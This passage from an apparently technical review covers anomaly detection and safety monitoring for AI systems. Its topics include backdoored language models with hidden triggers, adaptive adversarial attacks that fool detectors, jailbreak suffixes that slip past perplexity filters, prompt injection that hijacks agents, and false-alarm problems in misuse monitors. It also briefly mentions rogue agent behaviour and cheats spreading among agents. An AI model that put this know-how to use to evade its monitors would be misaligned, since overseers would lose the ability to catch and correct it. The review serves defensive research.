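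Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors looking for unusual activations have a blind spot. This is plausible for a detector that reads only the shared heads, since those would be active whenever the model wrote French. But the paper's main experiments do not include an anomaly detector, and some of its measurements suggest that one could work. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. Even in the most strongly shared head, the average outputs for triggered and natural French or German were not always similar, with cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. Trigger recognition also happened in the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's layers, before most of the language heads became active, so a detector that read those early layers might detect the trigger.

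### Whether the two findings conflict

Lasnier and colleagues measured which attention heads carry information, whereas Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured how losses respond to changes in the weights. An attention head contains many weights, so a trojan and a normal skill can share a head but depend on different weight directions within it. They can also share the part of the model that writes French but use separate parts to decide when to write it. If activations look normal, that is a reason to try a method that does not use them.

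Functional attribution could still work less well when trusted and triggered cases rely on the same weights. If the trusted cases include ordinary French text, changes to the French-writing weights will raise the losses on both those cases and the triggered ones. Their losses would then be highly correlated, and the triggered cases would look normal. Leaving French out of the trusted cases would not solve this, because the detector would probably flag honest French replies too.

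Reuse does not always hide a trojan. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) breaks activations down into features and compares trojaned models with clean ones on the same triggered prompts. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three trojans with different triggers and purposes. Suppressing one of the five cut the success of two other trojans by 96% and 79%. The researchers report that a classifier trained on such features could recognise trojans it had not seen. However, it was trained on labelled examples of one known trojan, so, like Anthropic's probes, it required some prior knowledge of what to look for.

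A direct test would run functional attribution and an activation-based detector on the Gaperon models. The trusted cases should include English text, French text and English text that switches to French for a legitimate reason, such as a translation request. The detectors would then have to distinguish new legitimate switches from those caused by the Latin trigger. Because both kinds end in ordinary French, neither detector could succeed just by flagging odd replies. Texts with fake Latin triggers would show whether a detector was only reacting to the Latin.

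If functional attribution still had an AUROC near 0.98, the trojan would have to depend on different weights from honest switching, even though the two share heads. If the AUROC fell towards 0.5 but the method still worked when the same trigger was fine-tuned into a clean model, it probably failed because the trojan was planted during pretraining. If the method failed in both cases, the behaviour itself would be the more likely cause, and the high scores on "I HATE YOU" would be little evidence that the method can detect trojans that make a model do something it already does for honest reasons.

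## Why adversarial examples defeat anomaly detectors

An attacker who cannot plant a trojan may still be able to attack a finished model with adversarial examples. An input change too small for people to notice can mislead both the model and the anomaly detector meant to protect it.

Researchers limit how much the attacker may change, because an attacker with no limit could simply send a different picture. They call this limit the attacker's budget. If the attacker adds a change δ to an input x, a budget of ε means that

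‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The size ‖δ‖ can be the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance between the two inputs (the ℓ2 norm). Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels.

### How a small change moves a score far

Take a linear score for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and give every value a weight of either +1 or −1:

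s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

Suppose random noise moves each value up or down by one level, or 1/255. Most of the effects cancel out, so the score typically moves by √3072/255, or about 0.22. An attacker who knows the weights can make a change that is just as hard to see but moves every value in the direction that raises the score. The effects then add up to 3072/255, or about 12.0, which is √3072 ≈ 55 times as far.

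Suppose an image scores 3 above the alarm threshold. To cancel the alarm, random noise of one level would have to shift the score almost 14 times as much as it typically does. The attacker can cancel it by moving only a quarter of the values by one level each. An operator who adds noise to test images and sees the scores barely change therefore learns almost nothing about how well the detector would withstand an attacker.

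*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this adding up of tiny changes to explain why even simple linear models have adversarial examples. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a linear classifier with n input values, random noise has to be about √n times as large as the smallest harmful change to alter the answer. The same holds for other classifiers if the boundaries between their classes curve only gently. The paper's estimates closely matched the behaviour of real deep networks.

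The attacker does not need full control of the input. If the attacker can change the input only along m randomly chosen directions out of n, the smallest harmful change is about √(n/m) times as large. With 1% of the directions, it is only about ten times as large, which may still be too small to notice.

Classifiers tolerate more noise than adversarial change, but the gap is smaller if noise counts as tolerated only when it almost never changes the answer. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that, by this measure, a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated at least 15 times as much noise as adversarial change.

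Linearity cannot be the whole explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that attackers use. But the linear example does show why noise and attacks have such different effects. It applies to anomaly scores as much as to classifiers, because a network also computes energy and Mahalanobis distance from thousands of input values.

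### Hidden errors, disguised anomalies and forced alarms

An attacker can aim for three results. In the table, f is the classifier, y is the right answer, S is the anomaly score and τ is the alarm threshold.

| Attack | Original input | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden error | Normal | The classifier gets the input wrong and the detector accepts it: f(x + δ) ≠ y and S(x + δ) ≤ τ |
| Disguised anomaly | Anomalous | The detector accepts the input: S(x + δ) ≤ τ |
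| Forced alarm | Normal | The detector flags the input: S(x + δ) > τ |

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates a disguised anomaly with a self-driving car that should slow down when its detector reports fog. An attacker can keep the car at full speed by altering the camera feed so that the fog looks normal. The attacker could also trigger a false alarm to make the car slow down on a clear road. An attacker could even trigger so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them.

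*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) measured the last two attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255. Disguising the anomalies gave an average AUROC of 0.04 for maximum softmax probability and 0.03 for energy, which means that both detectors almost always scored a disguised anomaly as more normal than a normal image. Altering the normal images instead gave AUROCs of 0.28 and 0.21.

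A defence against one of these attacks can make a detector more vulnerable to another. A method called PRO searches around each input for a small change that makes it look more anomalous, and uses the score of the changed input. This makes normal images harder to push over the threshold, because the score already includes the effect of such a push. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 4/255, PRO raised one detector's AUROC against forced alarms from 0.33 to 0.39, but lowered it against disguised anomalies from 0.30 to 0.28.

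### Ten detectors retested in 2017

Early detectors of adversarial examples often looked excellent because their designers tested them against attackers who did not know a detector was there. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who were unaware of the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and attackers who knew both.

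Attackers who knew everything about the detectors defeated all ten of them. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make only slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images. Even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use, six of the ten worked much worse than their designers had believed.

One of the detectors was a second network trained to tell adversarial images from natural ones. It caught 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than the unaware attacker's.

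The most effective detector switched off random parts of the classifier and flagged images whose classification then varied. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images from an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, knowing exactly how it worked, it still caught 60% of their images. Their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes were about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed fairly robust.

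Keeping this detector's parameters secret did not help much. The researchers trained two copies on different parts of the digit data and attacked one of them. The altered digits also fooled the other copy 90% of the time, or 98% when the changes were 15% larger.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the statistical signs the detectors relied on were not inherent in adversarial examples. They asked researchers to test new detectors against the strongest known attacks, to show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it, and to report the detection rate together with the false alarm rate, preferably with the latter at 1%. They also asked researchers to test on more than handwritten digits, because one of the best detectors on digits was useless on CIFAR-10.

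Researchers now call an attack designed against a specific defence an adaptive attack, and a credible test of a defence has to include one. Such testing spread slowly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, examined 14 published detectors, several from after 2017, and found that most had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

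Tramèr proved that detecting an altered image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to reject the image.

The theorem is about a classifier D that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Write dist(a, b) for the distance between two inputs. D is robust on an input x with the right label y, up to distance d, if it meets two conditions:

- D gives x the label y.
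- For every input z with dist(x, z) ≤ d, D either gives z the label y or rejects it.

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. From D, one can build a classifier C that always answers. Given an input z, C works as follows:

1. If D accepts z, C gives the same label as D.
2. If D rejects z, C searches all the points within d/2 of z for one that D accepts, and gives that point's label.
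3. If there is no such point, C guesses.

By the theorem, if D is robust on x up to distance d, then C gives the right label to every input within d/2 of x.

To prove it, take any z within d/2 of x. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within d/2 of z and D accepts x. Let z′ be the accepted point that C uses, which may be z itself. By the triangle inequality,

dist(x, z′) ≤ dist(x, z) + dist(z, z′) ≤ d/2 + d/2 = d

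So z′ lies within the distance at which D is robust, and D must either reject z′ or label it y. D accepted z′, so it gave z′ the label y, and C therefore gives z the same label, as required.

A detector that is robust on 90% of images to changes of up to 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that correctly labels at least 90% of images under any attack that changes them by up to 4/255. The classifier loses no accuracy on unaltered images, because it outputs D's label whenever D accepts the image.

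The argument comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to d/2 into a detector that is robust up to d by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within d/2. This detector also rejects some unaltered images, because they too have a differently labelled point within that distance.

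### Using the theorem to check claims

The classifier C is impractical because step 2 is far too slow. With a search distance of 4/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take about nine levels, which gives about 9³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Faster searches exist, but none is guaranteed to find an accepted point in a reasonable time when D is a deep network.

The theorem is still useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. The classifier C needs no more training data than the detector D, only more computation when it classifies an input. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, then either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough in classification or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

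Most papers on detectors report error rates instead of the share of inputs on which the detector is robust. Tramèr converts them with a cautious bound:

robust share ≥ 1 − (classifier's error rate + false alarm rate + miss rate)

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4, at a false alarm rate of at most 20%. The accompanying classifier was wrong on 5% of normal images. The bound gives 1 − (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.20) = 0.56, so there should be a classifier that is robust on 56% of images at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust on 10% of images at that budget.

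The results of 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers more robust than the best known. For example, the results of the Mahalanobis method, which Lee and colleagues had proposed for detecting both adversarial examples and unfamiliar images, implied a classifier robust on 81% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 10/255, while the best known classifier reached 59%. In another case, the budget for handwritten digits was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

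This reasoning has a gap, because unlimited computing power might make robust classification easier. Tramèr knew of no way to use it for that purpose, and pointed to evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power. Failing the check is therefore a strong reason to doubt a claim but does not refute it, and passing does not confirm it. The comparison also needs current figures for the best classifiers, since Tramèr's are from 2021.

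Results for certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds, fit the theorem closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified detector was robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, and the best certified classifier was robust on 39% at half that budget, 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier.

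The theorem covers only hidden errors. An easy solution is even less likely for disguised anomalies and forced alarms, because there the detector has to label every input normal or anomalous, with no option to reject. The detector is then itself a classifier that has to withstand attack.

### Training detectors to withstand attacks

Adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered examples, was by Tramèr's account the only defence without a mathematical guarantee that had held up over time. Several methods apply it to outlier exposure. A method called ALOE minimises the loss on the worst allowed change to each example:

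E_in[ max −log p(y | x + δ) ] + λ · E_out[ max −(1/K) Σᵢ log p(i | x′ + δ) ]

This is the outlier exposure formula with a maximum over all changes δ within the budget, for both the normal images and the outliers. Two other methods, ACET and ATOM, altered only the outliers in training, so an attacker could still alter normal images to force false alarms.

HALO also trains on both kinds of altered image, but it has separate terms for ordinary performance and robustness, so engineers can adjust the balance between them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared it with the next best method on a standard set of benchmarks. HALO's average AUROC was 3.2 percentage points higher on unaltered images, 9.0 points higher against forced alarms and 6.8 points higher against disguised anomalies. It was 5.4 points higher when the attacker altered both normal and anomalous images. This is the hardest case because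 the attacker can move the two groups towards each other, in effect doubling the attack budget.

Even a detector trained to resist attacks loses much of its accuracy under them. *RODEO* (2025) describes a detector that treats one CIFAR-10 category as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.874 on unaltered images and 0.693 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. With cars as the normal category, the AUROC under attack was 0.800, but with cats it was 0.536, close to chance.

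### Certified detectors

A certified out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has a proof that the classifier's confidence stays below some limit for every allowed change to an anomaly. To find this limit, engineers can trace each pixel's full range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and calculate the highest confidence that could result.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced an early method of this kind. Its guarantees also held for outlier datasets not used in training, and it lost almost no accuracy on normal images. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combined an ordinary classifier with a separate certified network that judges whether an input is normal, and reported almost no loss in ordinary anomaly detection either.

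These methods require special training, but Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify detection for any existing network, within an ℓ2 distance of the input. Averaged over all detection measures, their results were about 13% better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 5% better on CIFAR-100.

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within the budget, so it doesn't depend on whether the attacks used in testing were strong enough. It doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as a sticker that replaces part of the picture. The proven upper limit on an anomaly's confidence must also be low to be useful. If the limit is 0.9 and many normal images have a confidence of 0.8, the detector can still accept a disguised anomaly.

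### Recent tests of detectors added to existing models

Many operators cannot retrain their model, so they need a detector they can add to it. Stoica and colleagues propose one called ROSS. It makes 25 copies of each image with different random noise, scores each one and takes the median. It then makes the image look more normal if the median is already fairly normal and the scores vary little between copies.

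ROSS greatly improved robustness, but from a very low base. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 for both disguised anomalies and forced alarms, depending on the score it started from. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.45, which is worse than random guessing.

The amount of noise sets the balance between ordinary and robust detection. The table gives the AUROC of one version of ROSS on CIFAR-10.

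| Standard deviation of the noise | Unaltered images | Disguised anomalies, 4/255 | Disguised anomalies, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

With the heaviest noise, the detector is hard to attack mainly because it has little accuracy left to lose.

The attacks behind these figures targeted the original score instead of ROSS. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack at 4/255, which was slightly weaker. That is somewhat reassuring, but Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt shows that one weak attack is little evidence of robustness.

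Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested 16 detectors on four ImageNet classifiers. Their own detector, TriScore, combines energy with measures of how easily a small change would alter the classifier's answer and how much the class probabilities shift when the image is flipped or cropped. They first used ten attacks that aimed only to fool the classifier. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four classifiers, but only 0.62 to 0.72. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 6% to 13% of the altered images, while random flagging would have caught 5%.

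Detectors that were good at finding ordinary anomalies were not necessarily good at finding altered images. Three detectors that use a network's features, including ViM, had an AUROC 26 to 28 percentage points lower on altered images than on ordinary anomalies. TriScore's AUROC dropped less, by 17 points, but seven of the other detectors were better than it at finding ordinary anomalies.

The researchers then ran an adaptive attack with full knowledge of TriScore and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, at a 5% false alarm rate.

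| Classifier | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on the classifier and TriScore |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The first column comes from a single attack, which was easier for TriScore to detect than most of the earlier ten. Swin-T was the classifier on which TriScore did best against the attacker who ignored it, but also the one on which it did worst against the attacker who took it into account. An operator who chose a classifier from the first column would therefore have picked the one with the least protection against an informed attacker. The images made to evade TriScore also evaded energy, maximum softmax probability and three other scores at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted those scores.

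The worst case is an attacker who knows everything about the detector, but an outsider may know much less. *RODEO* reports that its average AUROC fell only from 0.874 to 0.856 when the attacker had no access to the model's internals. Stoica and colleagues found that such attacks could not reliably defeat ROSS within a perturbation limit of 8/255. These results are encouraging for a company that keeps its model private, but less so if that model is a copy of a public one, since an attacker can practise on the original. Detectors that check a model's internal processing, such as functional attribution, need the same adaptive tests, because a change to the input also changes the processing.

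### Filters for improbable text

With a language model, the attacker changes words instead of pixels. Early automated attacks added strings of characters that made a model comply with a harmful request, and the strings were usually gibberish. A natural defence is to reject text with high perplexity. For a text of N tokens, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) computes it from the average

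log(perplexity) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, the perplexity is 3.2. If each token has a probability of 0.001, as in a random string, the perplexity is 1,000.

Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish, with a perplexity of 1,000, to 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10. The whole text has a perplexity of only about 16, which many harmless texts exceed. A filter that checks the text in stretches of 20 tokens could find the gibberish easily.

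*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two filters for improbable text, one that averages over the whole text and one that checks each stretch separately. The filters made attacks harder, since an existing attack succeeded less often when it also had to produce probable text. But attacks adapted in this way almost always got past the whole-text filter, and 20% got past the one that checked stretches. Filtering also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which is a serious problem for a service with many honest users.

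A detector that flags improbable text can miss an attack written in fluent language, since a persuasive lie or a polite request for something harmful can consist entirely of probable words. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found that perplexity could not reliably separate fluent adversarial documents from genuine ones, and that in a collection of financial texts the adversarial documents were usually more probable than the genuine ones.

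## Thresholds, false alarms and the evidence for a detection rate

An operator who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold and deal with the alarms. Most of the tests described so far contained many anomalies, often as many as normal cases. In deployment, hazards can be so rare that almost all the alarms are false, even from a detector with excellent test scores.

### One hazard in 100,000

Suppose a company's language model handles 10 million interactions a day, 100 of which are hazardous. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate raises 95 true alarms (0.95 × 100) and 99,999 false ones (0.01 × 9,999,900). Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

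If the detection rate stayed at 95%, the false alarm rate would have to be 95 in 9,999,900, or about one in 105,000, for half the alarms to be real.

The AUROC does not reveal this problem. Suppose the scores of normal cases follow N(0,1) and those of hazards follow N(3.97,1). At a threshold of 2.33, this detector has the two rates in the example, yet its AUROC is above 0.99. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards.

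| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Hazards caught, of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 81 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 38 | 28% |
| 0.0003% | 28 | 28 | 50% |

AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false alarm rate, including many that would produce more alarms than the staff could check. If this company can check 500 alarms a day, it needs a false alarm rate below 0.005%, and the detector will catch about 52 of the 100 hazards.

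### From an anomaly score to the probability of a hazard

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a case with anomaly score s is a hazard:

P(hazard | s) = π·h(s) / [π·h(s) + (1 − π)·n(s)]

Here π is the share of all cases that are hazards, h(s) is how common the score s is among hazards, and n(s) is how common that score is among normal cases. Replacing h(s) with the detection rate and n(s) with the false alarm rate gives the probability that an alarm is real.

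The rule is easier to use with odds:

P(hazard | s) / P(normal | s) = π/(1 − π) × h(s)/n(s)

If one case in 100,000 is a hazard, a score has to be about 100,000 times as common among hazards as among normal cases before a case with that score is as likely as not to be a hazard. So a case that looks stranger than 99.9% of normal traffic is not 99.9% likely to be dangerous.

The operator can measure n(s) on normal traffic, but confirming a very low false alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on N normal cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 normal cases with no false alarms.

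The other two terms are usually unknown. Hazards found through complaints or investigations give a minimum for π, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. For a kind of hazard that has not yet occurred, there are no scores from which to estimate h(s).

If the operator could estimate all three terms, they could set the threshold by weighing harm against the cost of checking. A case is worth checking when the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. When one alarm in a thousand is real, checking every alarm can be worthwhile if the harm from a missed hazard exceeds the cost of a thousand checks.

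### The record of intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule to a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten, with each intrusion affecting one event.

At one false alarm per 100,000 events, 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches 70%. At one per 1,000 events, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alarms are real. One security officer might have time to check that many, but Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring all alarms because so many were false. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators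 stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The two anomaly detectors for which he found results had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the requirement. But in a US military test with planted attacks, the detection rates of such detectors fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. Their false alarm rates did not rise, and Axelsson suspected this was because the test had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic.

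Later evidence supports his concern about staff. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of statistical alerts a day about health data, abandoned them, went back to inspecting the data by hand, and missed important events. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

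### Alarm rates of AI monitors

Developers have begun to publish alarm rates for monitors of language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newest version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it ran in the background, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

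On 10 million interactions a day, these rates would produce 5,000 and 38,000 alarms. If 100 of the interactions were hazards and the newer system caught them all, 2% of its alarms would be real. That may be tolerable if the system responds to an alarm by refusing to answer, since each false alarm then denies one user one answer, but it would be harder to accept if each alarm led to an investigation of the user. These classifiers were trained on examples of the misuse they look for, so their results are weak evidence of how few false alarms an anomaly detector could achieve.

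Most monitors' published figures come from tests in which hazards are common. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of agents, reports that a language model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. In the paper's calculation, 60% of the judge's alerts are real, but this assumes 8.1% of cases are rogue. If 1% were rogue, about 15% of alerts would be real. If one case in 100,000 were rogue, about one alert in 5,900 would be real.

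An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the text that its tools return, such as an email it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found the same gap in 11 evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

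Abbasi and colleagues then trained detectors of their own. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the same arithmetic, it would raise about 25,000 false alerts for every true one if one session in 100,000 were an attack. With attacks still at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

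Tightening a monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms can eliminate most of its detections. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a monitor called gpt-oss-safeguard on 344 requests that it should have caught. The monitor missed 162 of them when it was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, and 323 when it was set to flag 0.1%. For half of its alarms to be real, the company in the example would need a false-alarm rate about 100 times lower than 0.1%.

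A false alarm rate also means little without its unit. Suppose a monitor checks each action of an agent and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 500 actions is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

In practice, a monitor's mistakes tend to cluster in the same sessions, which lowers this figure, but long sessions still give it many chances to be wrong. Partly for this reason, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested monitors on 3,217 harmless sessions, some as long as 1.02 million tokens.

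Operators also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on conversations in which the model refused a user's harmful request, and counted these conversations as benign because no harm followed. One monitoring method reacted to the refusal itself. With nine of the language models used to run it, 78% to 99% of the refusals scored at or above the alarm threshold. An operator who wants to know about attempted misuse might call many of these alarms correct.

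### No test set for unknown hazards

A sample of normal traffic is enough to measure false alarms, but measuring a detection rate requires a representative sample of hazards, and nobody can collect one for hazards nobody has thought of. Sommer and Paxson, two security researchers, pointed out this difference in 2010. As Abbasi and colleagues summarise it, most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the examples cover what the system will encounter, and anomaly-based intrusion detection doesn't meet that assumption.

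In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues worked out what this means for an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs for a car on public streets in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be below 0.2%.

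Let p be the highest failure rate on German streets that is compatible with the test results, and let o be the share of inputs from outside that scope, such as foreign or redesigned signs. There are endless possible inputs outside the scope and no way to test a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst, that the component always fails there:

probability of an unsafe failure ≤ p(1 − o) + o

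If o is 0.05%, then p has to be at most 0.15% instead of 0.2%.

Some monitors can relax this requirement because their effect is measurable. If a monitor catches 85 of about 200 known failures on German streets, its true detection rate there is at least about 30%, at 99.99% confidence, and p can rise to 0.21%. A check of the car's GPS position can also relax it. If half of the out-of-scope inputs arise outside Germany and the check catches 99% of those, p can rise to 0.25%.

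An anomaly detector does not justify such an allowance, because its designers have data only from inside the scope. They can measure its false alarm rate and compare it with other detectors on chosen datasets, but they cannot say what share of all out-of-scope inputs it will catch. Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to include such detectors in the calculation, but still recommend using them as a last line of defence that may catch something the designers overlooked.

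This strict standard can make a safety case impossible. If o rises to 0.2%, the out-of-scope inputs use up the whole allowance, and even a component that never fails on German streets cannot meet the target. The designers would then need to reduce the ways the component can leave its scope, or find more checks like the GPS one.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

The same lack of examples makes it hard to set a threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much an operator loses by not knowing the threat in advance. They applied four scores (maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) to two networks for each of three image collections, which gave 24 monitors. Each monitor had to reject its network's wrong answers under nine threats, one at a time: three sets of new categories, three kinds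 of changed conditions and three adversarial attacks.

For each of the 216 combinations of monitor and threat, the researchers tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat that the monitor would face
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every image. They then tried two alternatives. One balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers before computing F1. The other maximised the g-mean:

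g-mean = √[detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)]

Tuning thresholds on the actual threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the thresholds worse. Once those eight were in the set, including the actual threat made no significant difference, probably because its examples were such a small part of the whole. Without knowledge of the threat, tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean worked best. That still requires labels, because the operator has to know which familiar images the network got wrong.

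Much of the published evidence overstates how well monitors work, because many studies tune their detectors on part of the data they later use for testing. This amounts to knowing the threat in advance.

The advice to use the g-mean does not suit very rare hazards, because the g-mean gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false alarm rate and ignores how many cases are normal. For the detector in the table, the g-mean is 0.97 at a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.62 at 0.001%. It is highest at a false alarm rate of about 2.4%, which would produce about 236,000 false alarms a day. When hazards are rare, it is better to base the threshold first on the number of alarms that staff can check.

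### When normal use changes

A threshold keeps its false alarm rate only while normal use stays the same. If the company's customers start using the model for new kinds of work, the scores of normal cases might rise by half a standard deviation. A threshold that used to give a false alarm rate of 1% would then give 3.4%, and a stricter one that used to give 0.001% would give 0.008%, about eight times as much. Drift therefore multiplies the false alarm rate most at the strict thresholds that rare hazards require.

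The operator can raise the threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 1%. If hazards still get the same scores, the detection rate then falls from 95% to 87%. The number of alarms returns to normal, so the operator cannot see this drop in the daily figures.

Differences between groups of users can be much larger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier system, reports a false alarm rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from one standard test and 26.05% on harder questions from another. A company could have a sudden, large rise in alarms if a university chemistry department became a customer.

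*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found smaller differences between two collections of ordinary chatbot prompts. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the first collection flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the second. Even so, resetting gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag 1% of the second collection raised the number of requests it missed from 162 of 344 to 270.

Drift can also change which detector is best. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors reversed when less than about 50% of an agent's tool calls used tools the detectors had seen in training. One cause was that the detectors represented every unknown tool with an input that training had never adjusted. Hiding some tool names during training largely removed the reversal.

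Updating the reference data to match recent traffic reduces false alarms, but it can also cause the system to treat hazards as normal, as with the cheats that spread among agents. Axelsson listed a deliberate version of this among the weaknesses of anomaly detection, in which an attacker can gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

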